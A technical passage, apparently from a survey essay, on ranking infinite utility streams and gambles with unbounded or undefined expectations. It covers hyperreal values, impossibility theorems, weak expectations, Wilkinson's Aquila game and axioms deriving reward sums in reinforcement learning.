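Reordering finitely many stages never changes a stream's hyperreal value, but reordering infinitely many can change it greatly. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, ... is worth about ω/2. If we reorder it so that the 1s occur only at square-numbered stages, it is worth about √ω.

Putting a 0 in front of the stream 1, 2, 3, ... lowers its value by ω, although every benefit still arrives, one step later. The new stream, 0, 1, 2, 3, ..., is the original with 1 subtracted from every step. Ord points out that anyone who accepts Strong Pareto therefore has to rank it lower.

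Hyperreal values can also show how much better one endless future is than another. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that a civilisation with finite energy could live forever by hibernating between active periods of fixed length, with the hibernations growing exponentially longer. It would have infinitely many years of experience, but Ord estimates that those years may be worth only about log ω, compared with ω for constant activity.

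The method is incomplete when infinities occur inside a sum. A world with ω units of utility at every step should have the value ω × ω = ω². But a world with utilities 1, 3, 5, 7, ... also has the value ω², even though it is worse at every step, because its total after $n$ steps is $n^2$.

Hyperreal values also conflict with expected utility theory. One of the theory's axioms, *continuity*, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble that gives A with positive probability and C otherwise is worse than B. Suppose A is worth ω, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Every gamble with an ordinary positive probability $p$ of A is worth $p\omega$, which is more than 1, so none is worse than B. An agent that maximizes these values is therefore not coherent in the narrow sense. Ord thinks one could reasonably drop the axiom or restate it to allow infinitely small probabilities.

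### What no ranking can provide

Overtaking, catching-up and limit-discounted utilitarianism all satisfy Strong Pareto and *Finite Anonymity*, the condition that rearranging the utilities of finitely many steps leaves a stream equally good. But each leaves some pairs of streams unranked. A formula that satisfied both conditions and assigned every stream a real number, with better streams getting higher numbers, would rank every pair.

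Diamond's theorem of 1965 excludes formulas that are continuous, roughly meaning that small changes in the stage utilities can't make the value jump. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that dropping continuity doesn't help. No real-valued function satisfies Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity on the set of all infinite utility streams. The theorem holds even if every stage utility is 0 or 1, as the following argument shows:

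1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$. For each real number $p$ between 0 and 1, let $x(p)$ be the stream that has a 1 at time $n$ if $r_n < p$ and a 0 otherwise.
2. Change a single 0 in $x(p)$ to a 1, and call the result $y(p)$. By Strong Pareto, $y(p)$ has a higher value than $x(p)$.
3. If $q$ is larger than $p$, then $x(q)$ has all the 1s of $x(p)$ and infinitely many others. By Finite Anonymity, we can move the added 1 in $y(p)$ to one of these other times without changing its value. Since $x(q)$ has still more 1s, its value is higher than that of $y(p)$.
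4. The values of $x(p)$ and $y(p)$ are therefore the ends of an interval, and the intervals for different $p$ don't overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as there are real numbers between 0 and 1. But we can list all the fractions, and we can't list all the real numbers.

This rules out a numerical formula, but not a ranking. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete and transitive rankings satisfy Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity. His proof uses the axiom of choice, which lets a mathematician make infinitely many selections without giving a rule for them.

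Later work showed that the axiom is unavoidable. In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Zame (2007) considered rankings of infinite utility streams that are complete, transitive, unaffected by finite rearrangements and consistent with the Pareto ordering. Zame proved that the axioms used in almost all of formal economics don't settle whether such a ranking exists, and that nobody can describe one explicitly even if one exists.

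Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, showed that any complete, Paretian and finitely anonymous ranking of infinite utility streams would imply that a non-Ramsey set exists. A non-Ramsey set is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and others outside it. Proving that such a collection exists requires the axiom of choice.

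Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample to Zame's Theorem 1 in a correction that shares his paper's main title, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* They say his remaining results, which form the core of the paper, are unaffected. Jonsson and Voorneveld attribute the result about the axiom of choice to Theorem 4.

Every criterion for bounded streams therefore has to give something up:

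| Criterion | Strong Pareto | Finite Anonymity | Ranks every pair | Explicit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted sum | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Discounted sum | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lower long-run average | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Banach limit | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overtaking | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Catching-up | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Limit-discounted utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
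| Hyperreal value, one fixed ultrafilter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An agent that ranks options only by overtaking violates the completeness axiom of expected utility theory, which requires the agent to rank every pair of options. The discounted sum avoids this problem by treating dates unequally. The theorems show the drawbacks of being complete, impartial between dates and responsive to every benefit at once. They don't show that an agent must give up coherence, because Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity aren't axioms of expected utility theory.

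### Comparing gambles state by state

Uncertain options can have infinite or undefined expected totals even when every outcome is finite. Here too, we can sometimes compare options by the expected difference between them. The two jobs described earlier both have infinite expected totals, but one pays an extra 10 on the first day. If both jobs would last equally long, the expected difference between them is 10.

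In 2008, the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed ranking options by this expected difference, which he called *relative expectation*. *Decision theory without finite standard expected value* (Vallentyne and Lauwers, 2014) illustrates it with a variant of the St Petersburg gamble that pays 0.2 less than the original if the first flip lands heads and 1 more otherwise. The expected difference is $-0.2/2 + 1/2 = 0.4$, so it is worth paying up to 0.4 to swap the original for the variant.

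Relative expectations don't tell us how the Pasadena game compares with receiving nothing. The difference between the two is the Pasadena game itself, whose contributions of 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on have a sum that depends on their order. Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing it by its *weak expectation*. This is the number $v$, if there is one, for which the average payoff over many independent plays is very likely to be close to $v$. More exactly, for every margin $e > 0$,

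$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\Pr\big(|\text{average payoff over } n \text{ plays}-v|<e\big)=1 .$$

For the Pasadena game, $v$ is ln 2, or about 0.69. Someone who pays 0.70 per play is almost certain to be behind after enough plays, and someone who pays 0.68 is almost certain to be ahead. But the average never converges, because rare, enormous payoffs keep moving it away from ln 2, though less and less often. The game therefore has only a weak expectation. A *strong* expectation would require the average to converge with probability 1, and Vallentyne and Lauwers note that a finite strong expectation exists only when there is an ordinary expected value.

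They also explain where the number comes from. A gamble has a finite weak expectation if and only if it meets two conditions:

- *Large payoffs are rare enough.* The probability of a payoff larger in size than $x$, multiplied by $x$, must approach 0 as $x$ grows. In the Pasadena game, payoffs larger than $2^n/n$ have a total probability of $1/2^n$, and the product is $1/n$.
- *The truncated expectations converge.* We replace all payoffs above some size with 0, calculate the ordinary expected value, and raise the limit. This adds the contributions in order of payoff size, and here they approach ln 2.

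Repeated play therefore gives a reason to choose one order of summation, though a weaker one for someone who will play only once, since she will never see the average. Vallentyne finds the principle of weak expectations compelling in general, while his coauthor Lauwers accepts it only for gambles with a single stage.

Weak expectations can also be very sensitive to outcomes that nobody will ever see. Raising each gain in the Pasadena game by 1 per cent adds $0.01 \times (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + \dots)$ to the weak expectation, which makes it infinite. But these additions total 1 only if we include outcomes that take more than $10^{86}$ flips.

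Vallentyne and Lauwers combine both proposals by taking the weak expectation of the difference. Suppose one game pays the St Petersburg prize, and another pays the St Petersburg prize plus the Pasadena prize for the same flips. Both have infinite value. The difference, which is the Pasadena prize, has no ordinary expected value, but its weak expectation is ln 2, so the second game is better by ln 2. If the difference has no single weak expectation, they use an interval. For example, one gamble might be better than another by at least 0 and at most 1, with no more precise answer.

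Vallentyne and Lauwers tentatively hold that two gambles can be compared only through the difference between them. Suppose two tickets depend on the same St Petersburg flips, and one further coin toss decides which ticket pays. The tickets offer the same chances of the same prizes, but the difference between them is a gamble in which each gain is as likely as a loss of the same size. This gamble has no weak expectation, or even a finite interval, so the two authors reach the odd conclusion that the tickets are incomparable, not equally good.

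### When time and chance disagree

The agent also has to decide whether to add up differences over time first or over possibilities first. Tarsney and Wilkinson mention that two attractive principles can conflict here. An option is better by *statewise dominance* if it turns out better in every possible state, and better by *ex ante Pareto* if it gives every location in time a better prospect.

The following offer makes the conflict concrete. A fair coin decides a number $n$, the flip on which heads first appears. The agent then loses $(2n-1)2^n$ at time $n$ and gains $2n \times 2^n$ at time $n+1$:

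| First heads | Probability | Loss | Gain one step later | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | 1/2 | 2 at time 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Flip 2 | 1/4 | 12 at time 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Flip 3 | 1/8 | 40 at time 3 | 48 | 8 |

The agent comes out ahead in every state, so by statewise dominance it should accept the offer. But judged by the expected change at each time, the offer is always bad, because that change is −1 at every time. For example, it is $4/2 - 12/4$ at time 2 and $16/4 - 40/8$ at time 3.

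The same conflict arises under overtaking. An agent that compares partial sums of *expected* stage utilities declines the offer, because accepting would leave it further behind at every step. An agent that first totals the utility in each history accepts, and its expected gain is infinite. Expected utility theory supports the second procedure, as it did for the gambler who staked everything in every round. But the standard theory assumes finite expectations, so it can't be applied here without an extension.

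### A future without an expected value

Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that real choices resemble these gambles, contrived as they may seem. He imagines that civilisation spreads to clusters so far apart that a disaster in one can't affect the others. Each cluster may found new ones or die out. The total value of the future is proportional to the sum of all the clusters' lifetimes, and in the simplest version this value is equally likely to be positive or negative.

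He represents such a future by the *Aquila game*, in which the total value $v$ has the probability density

$$p(v)=\frac{a}{b+|v|^{3/2}}$$

for some positive constants $a$ and $b$. Its tails are very heavy. Exceeding a very large total is only ten times as likely as exceeding one a hundred times larger. The expected gains and the expected losses are both infinite, so the game has no expected value. Mixing it with some better-behaved prospect doesn't help, since any positive probability of playing it leaves the whole expectation undefined.

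The cluster model's finite totals have such heavy tails only if clusters found new ones exactly as fast as they die out, though Wilkinson says that at least as fast is enough. If clusters die out faster, the expected sum of their lifetimes is finite. If they reproduce faster, there is a positive chance that they never all die out, which makes the total infinite, and Wilkinson sets infinite outcomes aside.

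However, uncertainty about the rates can bring the problem back. With one cluster at the start, the expected sum of lifetimes is 1/(death rate − birth rate). If all small positive gaps between the rates are about equally likely, averaging over them gives an infinite expectation.

Wilkinson tests the proposed extensions on several choices. He uses a later version of relative expectation that matches outcomes by rank instead of by state, comparing median with median and so on. For the last two rows of the table, the future is more likely to be good than bad:

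| Choice | Relative expectation | Weak expectation | Wilkinson's preferred method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two breakfast cereals with the same effect on the future | Equal | No verdict | Equal |
| Saving a life now, with the far future unchanged | Better | No verdict | Better |
| Making a surviving civilisation more likely to go well | Better | No verdict | Better |
| Making civilisation more likely to survive | No verdict | No verdict | Better |

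His preferred method, *invariant value theory*, leaves out the best and worst outcomes, up to a small probability ε at each end. It averages the rest and then lets ε shrink to 0. To cover all these choices, he applies the method to differences. If $v_A(P)$ is the value that option A falls below with probability $P$, then A is at least as good as B if

$$\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\int_{\varepsilon}^{1-\varepsilon}\big(v_A(P)-v_B(P)\big)\,dP \ge 0 .$$

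The Aquila game is worth 0 on this method, because its gains and losses cancel at every ε. This result depends on trimming the same probability from both ends. If we trimmed twice as much from the bottom as from the top, the same game would be infinitely good. Wilkinson replies that only equal trimming gives every symmetrical gamble the value at its centre. This is a reasonable motivation, but it makes the value of the future depend on a convention about its most extreme outcomes.

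The method also implies that, if the game favours good futures, even a tiny increase in the chance of survival is worth more than any finite benefit in the present. Wilkinson thinks any risk-neutral extension that can compare these options will probably share this result.

An agent could avoid this by giving very large totals less than proportional weight. Wilkinson suggests taking the square root of the total's size and keeping its sign, but the Aquila game still has no expectation under that function. A cube root is enough, as is any bounded utility function. An agent who uses any of these functions is no longer risk-neutral about total value.

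Invariant value theory keeps risk neutrality but violates independence when applied to differences. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, can change which one ranks higher. Wilkinson reports that any theory keeping independence for such gambles must violate another very plausible condition.

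## Does coherence require a sum over time at all?

Overtaking gives up completeness, hyperreal values give up continuity, and invariant value theory gives up independence. These are three of the four axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility in the 1940s. Textbooks usually state the axioms for lotteries over prizes, but the prizes can be whole histories. Let A, B and C be lotteries that each give probabilities to finitely many histories, and let $pA + (1-p)C$ be the lottery that runs A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. The axioms are:

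- *Completeness.* The agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence.* For any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, A is at least as good as B exactly when $pA + (1-p)C$ is at least as good as $pB + (1-p)C$.
- *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

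An agent's preferences obey all four if and only if some history utility $U$ exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected $U$. The preferences determine $U$ except for its zero point and unit.

None of the axioms mentions time. They treat a whole history as a single outcome and don't restrict how its utility depends on what happens at each step. In *Why you must maximize expected utility*, which defends the axioms, the LessWrong writer Benja defines an outcome as everything the agent cares about in a complete description of the world, past, present and future.

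The converse of the theorem also holds, so ranking lotteries by the expected value of any bounded $U$ satisfies the axioms. The ranking is complete and transitive because the ordering of the real numbers is. Independence holds because mixing A and B with the same C multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by $p$, which can't change its sign. Continuity holds because the expected utility of a mixture of A and C changes continuously from one value to the other as $p$ changes.

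If a lottery has infinitely many possible histories, $U$ must also be *measurable*, which roughly means that the agent's probabilities determine how likely $U$ is to exceed any given level. The upper and lower limits and the upper and lower long-run averages are measurable, but some Banach limits are not.

No axiom therefore forbids an agent to use the limit criterion and ignore the extra 10 in stream R, however foolish that may be.

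### The axiom that produces a sum

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) ask what else an agent's preferences must satisfy before a sum can represent them. They examine a claim by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards). Sutton holds that we can think of every goal as maximizing the expected total of some reward signal.

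The utility of a finite history can trivially be written as a sum of rewards. If $u(h)$ is the utility of a finite history $h$, and we define the reward for a further step $t$ as $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, the rewards add up to the final utility because the intermediate terms cancel. But such a reward can depend on everything that happened before the step, whereas Bowling and colleagues want a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the step itself.

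To get it they add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. The idea is that putting a step $t$ in front of both A and B makes the agent's preference between them $\gamma(t)$ times as strong, where $\gamma(t)$ is between 0 and 1. Strength of preference isn't part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern vocabulary, so they express it as indifference between two lotteries:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A .$$

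The sum follows in a few lines. Taking expected utilities, multiplying by $1+\gamma(t)$ and rearranging gives

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big].$$

Now let B be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of the single step $t$. The equation becomes $u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$. Applying it again and again to a history $t_1, t_2, t_3, \dots$ gives

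$$r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3) + \dots$$

Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms together are equivalent to this form, which is a discounted sum if $\gamma$ is a constant below 1 and the undiscounted sum if $\gamma$ is always 1.

The case $\gamma = 1$ is a real restriction on what an agent may care about. Suppose $t$ is a day of queuing, A is a week's holiday and B is a week's work. The agent must be indifferent between these two coin tosses:

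| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | queue, then holiday | work |
| Second toss | queue, then work | holiday |

Both tosses give an even chance of the queue, of the holiday and of the work, and they differ only in what follows the queue. Someone who finds a dull day easier to bear when a holiday follows will prefer the first toss, which violates the axiom.

Bowling and colleagues also prove that, given the other four axioms, the fifth axiom with $\gamma = 1$ is equivalent to *additivity*, a condition on lotteries from earlier work by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. It applies to pairs of lotteries in which one gives $h_1 \cdot A$ with probability $p$ and C otherwise, and the other gives $h_1 \cdot B$ with probability $p$ and D otherwise. The agent's preference between them must stay the same if any other past $h_2$ replaces $h_1$ in both. The first lottery is at least as good as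 the second when $p\,[u(h_1 \cdot A) - u(h_1 \cdot B)]$ is at least $(1-p)\,[u(D) - u(C)]$, so by varying $p$, C and D we can measure the utility gap between $h_1 \cdot A$ and $h_1 \cdot B$ as finely as we like. Additivity therefore requires this gap to be the same after every past, including the empty one, which is what $\gamma = 1$ means.

The diner who dislikes eating fish twice in a row breaks the fifth axiom for every permitted $\gamma$. Suppose one dinner of fish is worth 2 to her and one of vegetables 1, while fish twice is worth 2 and fish followed by vegetables is worth 3. She prefers fish by 1 at first, but after a dinner of fish she prefers vegetables by 1, so $\gamma$ would have to be −1. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) mentions research on another such goal, keeping a total within a range. If the range is 90 to 110, the agent wants another 10 when it has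 85 but not when it has 105.

We can restore a sum in both cases by describing each step more fully, so that "fish" and "fish again" count as different steps. Boutilier and colleagues did the same with the undelivered letter. But if the description of a step can include the entire past, the axiom no longer rules anything out, and the sum is trivial again.

### From finite histories to endless ones

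The theorem is about lotteries over finite histories. To rank policies that run forever, Bowling and colleagues also assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some time on, the agent weakly prefers the lottery over histories that the first has produced so far to the one that the second has produced. With $\gamma = 1$, this amounts to comparing expected partial sums, as the overtaking criterion does.

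The resulting ranking of policies can violate the axioms that the ranking of finite lotteries obeys. Completeness fails because two policies that keep exchanging the lead remain unranked. Continuity also fails, as shown by a gamble that gives Q with probability $p$ and a stream of zeros otherwise. For any $p > 0$, however small, the gamble's expected partial sum, $p(T-99)$, eventually exceeds 10, so the gamble beats P.

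The rule also takes expectations before taking the limit as the number of rounds grows. If the gambler who stakes everything in every round gets her gains and losses as rewards, her expected total after $n$ rounds is $1.2^n - 1$. By this rule, betting forever is better than never betting, although she is certain to go broke.

Bowling and colleagues say that their assumption is only one simple way of handling endless sequences, and Abel and Ho repeat the point. The assumption also matters for the long-run average. Bowling and colleagues prove that a policy with a higher average eventually has the higher expected total, and that if two policies have equal averages, the one with the higher bias does. Their rule therefore refines the average by breaking ties. It prefers R to Q, while someone who cares only about the average is indifferent between them. Abel and Ho list average reward among the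 kinds of goal that can express more than a Markov reward can.

### Discount factors that vary

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already derived a similar formula from premises that apply to endless futures directly. His agent ranks *prospects*, each consisting of a current state and a policy to follow from there. He assumes that these preferences don't depend on the date or on how the agent reached the state. To the four standard axioms he adds three:

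- *Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.* Two policies that would produce the same course of events from a state are equally good in that state.
- *Dynamic consistency.* The agent ranks later plans in the same way just before and just after taking an action.
- *Horizon continuity.* If the agent follows a policy for $n$ steps and then switches to any other, the value of doing so approaches the value of the original policy as $n$ grows.

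Take a state $s$ and an action $a$. The agent has one utility function for later plans just before acting, and another just after acting, when it doesn't yet know which state comes next. By dynamic consistency, both functions rank all later plans alike, including randomised ones. Utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero and their unit, so one must equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the other:

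$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\, E\big[U(s', \Pi)\big],$$

where $\Pi$ is the later plan and $s'$ the next state. The constant $R$ acts as the reward, and the multiple $\Gamma$ acts as a discount factor.

The argument doesn't require $\Gamma$ to be the same for every action. That seems right, since one step might take an afternoon and another a year. Pitis gives an example with three parallel paths along a cliff, where the walker can jump down but can't climb back up. He assigns utilities to seven routes. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, a model that fits five of the routes ranks the other two in the wrong order, and he shows that no other fixed factor works either.

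$\Gamma$ can even exceed 1 for some actions. Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had earlier excluded this by assuming that every imaginable history has a utility within fixed bounds. If an action had $\Gamma = 1.1$ and no reward of its own, repeating it fifty times before a history worth 1 would produce a history worth about 117, and enough further repetitions would push the value past any bound. Pitis answers that an agent needn't have preferences about histories that can't occur. A chess player, for example, has no reason to evaluate a game in which White makes the same opening move over and over.

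Horizon continuity is a stronger requirement than it looks. The undiscounted sum often violates it, as in Wyeth and Hutter's waiting example, and the limit and the average violate it whenever switching after $n$ steps changes the long-run level. Pitis notes that the undiscounted sum satisfies all his axioms in problems that end.

### Would violating these axioms cost the agent anything?

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) warns that writing down a Markov reward commits an agent to all five of Bowling's axioms. The paper's objections concern the standard axioms, such as completeness, which requires an agent to compare happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with breakfast. Some philosophers think such things have no common measure.

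Independence conflicts with the choices many people make in the Allais paradox. They choose a certain million over a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of a million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they choose a 10 per cent chance of five million over an 11 per cent chance of a million. The second pair of options is the same as the first, except that an 89 per cent chance of a million has been replaced in both options with an 89 per cent chance of nothing. According to independence, that change shouldn't affect the choice.

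These are serious objections to expected utility theory, but they apply equally to maximizing an expected limit and maximizing an expected sum. A defender of the sum needs an argument for the temporal axiom in particular. Some researchers assume the result. For example, *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) takes as an axiom that a reward function expresses the agent's preferences over lotteries on infinite histories, though it notes that one could start from more basic axioms.

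The best-known arguments for the standard axioms are that agents who violate them can be exploited. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each of three swaps and end up with what she had at the start, but three pence poorer. Could a trader similarly exploit an agent whose utility isn't a sum over time?

Suppose the agent ranks policies by the expected value of one fixed, bounded $U$, and that lost pennies are part of the history and lower $U$. If one available policy leaves the agent worse off than another in every possible state, its expected utility is lower, so the agent won't choose it. This holds however $U$ depends on time. Avoiding certain loss therefore doesn't require $U$ to be a sum, at least for an agent that has a best policy and evaluates whole policies.

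Such an agent doesn't abandon its plans either. The diner who plans to have fish and then vegetables still wants the vegetables when the second evening comes. The expected utility of a plan includes, for each finite past $h$ that might occur, the probability of $h$ times the expected utility of what the plan does next. If a better continuation were available after $h$, adopting it in advance would have improved the whole plan. Bowling and colleagues call this *sequential consistency* and note that it follows from independence, without their fifth axiom. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also requires an agent always to agree with its future self, but lets its preferences depend on the whole past.

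The argument is less reassuring when there is no best policy, as with the go player who keeps paying for lessons and never plays. One could take this as a reason to make $U$ continuous, so that a best policy exists, but it doesn't support the undiscounted sum, which leads to the same problem in the waiting example. Continuity doesn't imply additivity either, since an agent can have a continuous $U$ and still dislike repetition.

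Benja doubts that the threat of exploitation justifies even the standard axioms, because an agent could limit its violations to times when nobody can take advantage of them. He instead defends independence by arguing that any agent with a consistent direction in which to steer the world must obey it, though he thinks such an agent could reject continuity. An aim such as "keep the lamp burning as often as possible in the long run" is also a direction in which to steer the world.

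### A coherent utility that no sum can express

So far, an agent's utility has failed to be a sum of rewards only because we required that no reward depend on the past. With an infinite future, some utilities can't be written as a sum even if rewards can depend on the past.

Suppose a guard wants to keep returning to a certain gate. Let $U$ be 1 if the guard visits the gate infinitely often and 0 otherwise. The expected value of $U$ is the probability of infinitely many visits. Since $U$ is bounded and measurable, an agent that maximizes this probability obeys the axioms. If each visit has a stage utility of 1 and every other step has 0, $U$ is the upper limit of the stream of stage utilities.

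Suppose that $U$ were a sum of stage utilities that converges for every history, where the stage utility at time $t$ may depend on everything up to time $t$. Any discount factors, fixed or varying, can be part of the stage utilities. We can then construct a history as follows:

1. Keep the guard away from the gate. If he stayed away forever, $U$ would be 0, so the partial sums would approach 0. At some finite time the partial sum must therefore fall below 1/3. Stop there.
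2. From then on, have the guard visit the gate at every step. If he did so forever, $U$ would be 1, so the partial sum must at some finite time exceed 2/3. Stop there.
3. Go back to the first step and repeat without end.

Each round includes at least one visit, so the guard visits the gate infinitely often and $U$ is 1. But the partial sums fall below 1/3 and rise above 2/3 infinitely many times, so they don't converge. This contradicts the assumption, so no such stage utilities exist.

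The proof requires that the stage utility at each time not depend on the future. Otherwise we could put all of $U$ into the first step and give every other step 0. The proof also applies to the lower long-run average of a stream of 0s and 1s, because continuing with 0s forever gives 0 and continuing with 1s forever gives 1, whatever came before. It doesn't apply to the ordinary limit, but only because that limit is undefined for streams that keep oscillating. Where the limit exists, it is the sum of the changes in level.

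A utility function can jump at infinity and still be a sum over time. If the guard only has to visit the gate once, we can give him 1 at the first visit and 0 at every other time. Requiring infinitely many visits is different because no finite history guarantees success or rules it out.

This kind of utility can also rank policies that tie on the undiscounted sum. The two increasingly careful policies in Ross's series of trips tie in this way, but an agent that wants to return home infinitely often values one at 0.5 and the other at about 0.99.

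### Adding up revisions of expectation

A defender of sums has a clever reply. At each time the agent has an expectation of $U$ based on what has happened so far. Write $M_n$ for that expectation after $n$ steps of a policy $\pi$. For any bounded and measurable $U$,

$$U = M_0 + (M_1 - M_0) + (M_2 - M_1) + \dots \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

Paul Lévy proved that as an agent sees more of a history, its expectation of any bounded history utility approaches the true value. Every such utility therefore equals the agent's initial expectation plus a sum of later revisions, each of which depends only on a finite past.

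This is consistent with the guard example because it holds only with probability 1. Suppose the guard tosses a fair coin each day and visits the gate on heads. With probability 1 he visits infinitely often, so his expectation is 1 from the start and he never revises it. The sum is therefore 1 in every possible history, even the one where the coin always lands tails and $U$ is 0, though that history has probability zero.

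The revisions are also poor candidates for stage utilities. In Ross's trips, consider the policy of going 1 step out, then 2, then 3 and so on:

| Trip | Chance of getting back | Expectation before | Revision if it gets back | Revision if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | +1/6 | −1/2 |
| 2 | 8/9 | 2/3 | +1/12 | −2/3 |
| 3 | 15/16 | 3/4 | +1/20 | −3/4 |

Under this policy, the first safe return raises the agent's expectation by 1/6. If the agent instead plans to go 1 step out every time, it is certain to fail eventually, so its expectation is always 0 and the same return leaves it unchanged. These revisions depend on the agent's plans and on how dangerous it believes the trips are, whereas a stage utility is supposed to measure how good the step is.

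The expected revision on each trip is zero. For the first trip, it is $\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac16 - \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0$. This is true of every policy, because an agent that expected to raise its estimate should have raised it already. An agent maximizing the expected total of its revisions would therefore be indifferent between all policies. The difference in value between good and bad policies comes entirely from $M_0$, the expected history utility that the sum was meant to replace.

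Pitis offers a related construction that does guide action. For any fixed discount factor below 1, he defines rewards that make the agent's best policy optimal and give it the right value:

$$R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \delta\, E[U^*(s')],$$

where $U^*$ is the utility of acting optimally from then on. But we can calculate these rewards only after solving the original problem, and they may rank the inferior policies wrongly, as in the cliff example. A discounted sum can thus reproduce an agent's best behaviour without being what the agent values.

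### When utility has no upper bound

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers lotteries with finitely many outcomes, but an endless future easily produces lotteries with infinitely many. The 2013 LessWrong post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that the axioms alone don't require an agent to maximize expected utility over such lotteries, because independence constrains only finite mixtures. Using the axiom of choice, the post constructs an agent that obeys all four axioms but assigns some infinite lottery a value different from its expected utility.

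Most people would want to rule out such an agent, and a natural way to do so is to require that improving the prizes never makes a lottery worse. Together with the axioms, this requirement forces utility to be bounded. Suppose utility has no upper bound. Then for every $n$ there is an outcome worth at least $2^n$, and the agent could face a lottery that gives such an outcome with probability $1/2^n$. Replacing all but the first $N$ prizes with something worth 0 leaves a finite lottery worth at least $N$. The full lottery is at least as good as that for every $N$, so no finite number can be its value. Any chance of it, however small, would then outweigh the difference between outcomes worth 1 and 2, which violates continuity.

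This is a problem for the undiscounted sum in particular. Under additivity, if one good day is worth 1, then $n$ good days are worth $n$, so utility is unbounded unless every kind of day is worth 0. An agent with additive utility therefore can't obey continuity for all lotteries over how many good days it will have. The discounted sum, the upper and lower limits, and the long-run averages avoid this problem when stage utilities are bounded, because they are then bounded too.

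For an agent that gives every computable environment some probability, de Blanc's theorem makes it difficult to keep unbounded utility by refusing to consider such lotteries. One way out that de Blanc left open was for utility to depend on the world and not on the agent's perceptions. An unfinished note, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, sketches a similar argument for that case. In it, a short program simulates one long, happy life an enormous number of times, and that number can grow far faster than the program's probability falls.

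Another option is to weaken the meaning of coherence. Bruno de Finetti asked an agent to name a fair price for each gamble, at which it would buy or sell. Its prices are coherent if no finite set of trades at those prices would lose at least some fixed amount in every state. For bounded gambles, coherent prices equal expected values. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, extend the idea to unbounded gambles by letting an agent value a gamble above every finite price.

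Their main example uses three St Petersburg gambles. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads, on toss $n$, and toss a second coin once. Gamble Z pays $2^n$. Gamble X pays $2^{n+1}$ if the second coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails, and gamble Y does the reverse. If the second coin lands heads, the payoffs are:

| First heads | Z | X | Y | X + Y − 2Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
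| Toss 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Toss 3 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 2 |

If it lands tails, X and Y swap payoffs. All three gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes: 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4 and so on. But X and Y together always pay 2 more than two copies of Z. An agent that was indifferent between all three would exchange X for Z and Y for Z, and lose 2 for certain.

To avoid that loss, the agent has to value X or Y above Z, although all three have the same distribution. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theory can't express such a preference, because it treats gambles with the same distribution as the same lottery. So with unbounded utility, avoiding certain loss can conflict with caring only about the probabilities of outcomes.

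The conflict doesn't require enormous prizes at any one time. Suppose three jobs each pay 1 a day, and the payoffs in the table are the number of days each job lasts. An agent that maximizes the undiscounted sum faces the same conflict, even though no stage utility exceeds 1.

Seidenfeld and colleagues find that de Finetti's standard is also permissive. A gamble that pays the number of tosses until the first heads has an expected value of 2, but an agent could price it at 3 without exposing itself to certain loss through trades in bounded gambles. The higher price causes a problem only if the agent also gives the same price to all gambles with the same distribution. There are two other gambles with the same distribution as the first whose payoffs always add up to the number of tosses plus 2. If all three gambles cost 3, the pair costs 6, but by the agent's own price for the first gamble,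 the pair is worth only $3 + 2 = 5$.

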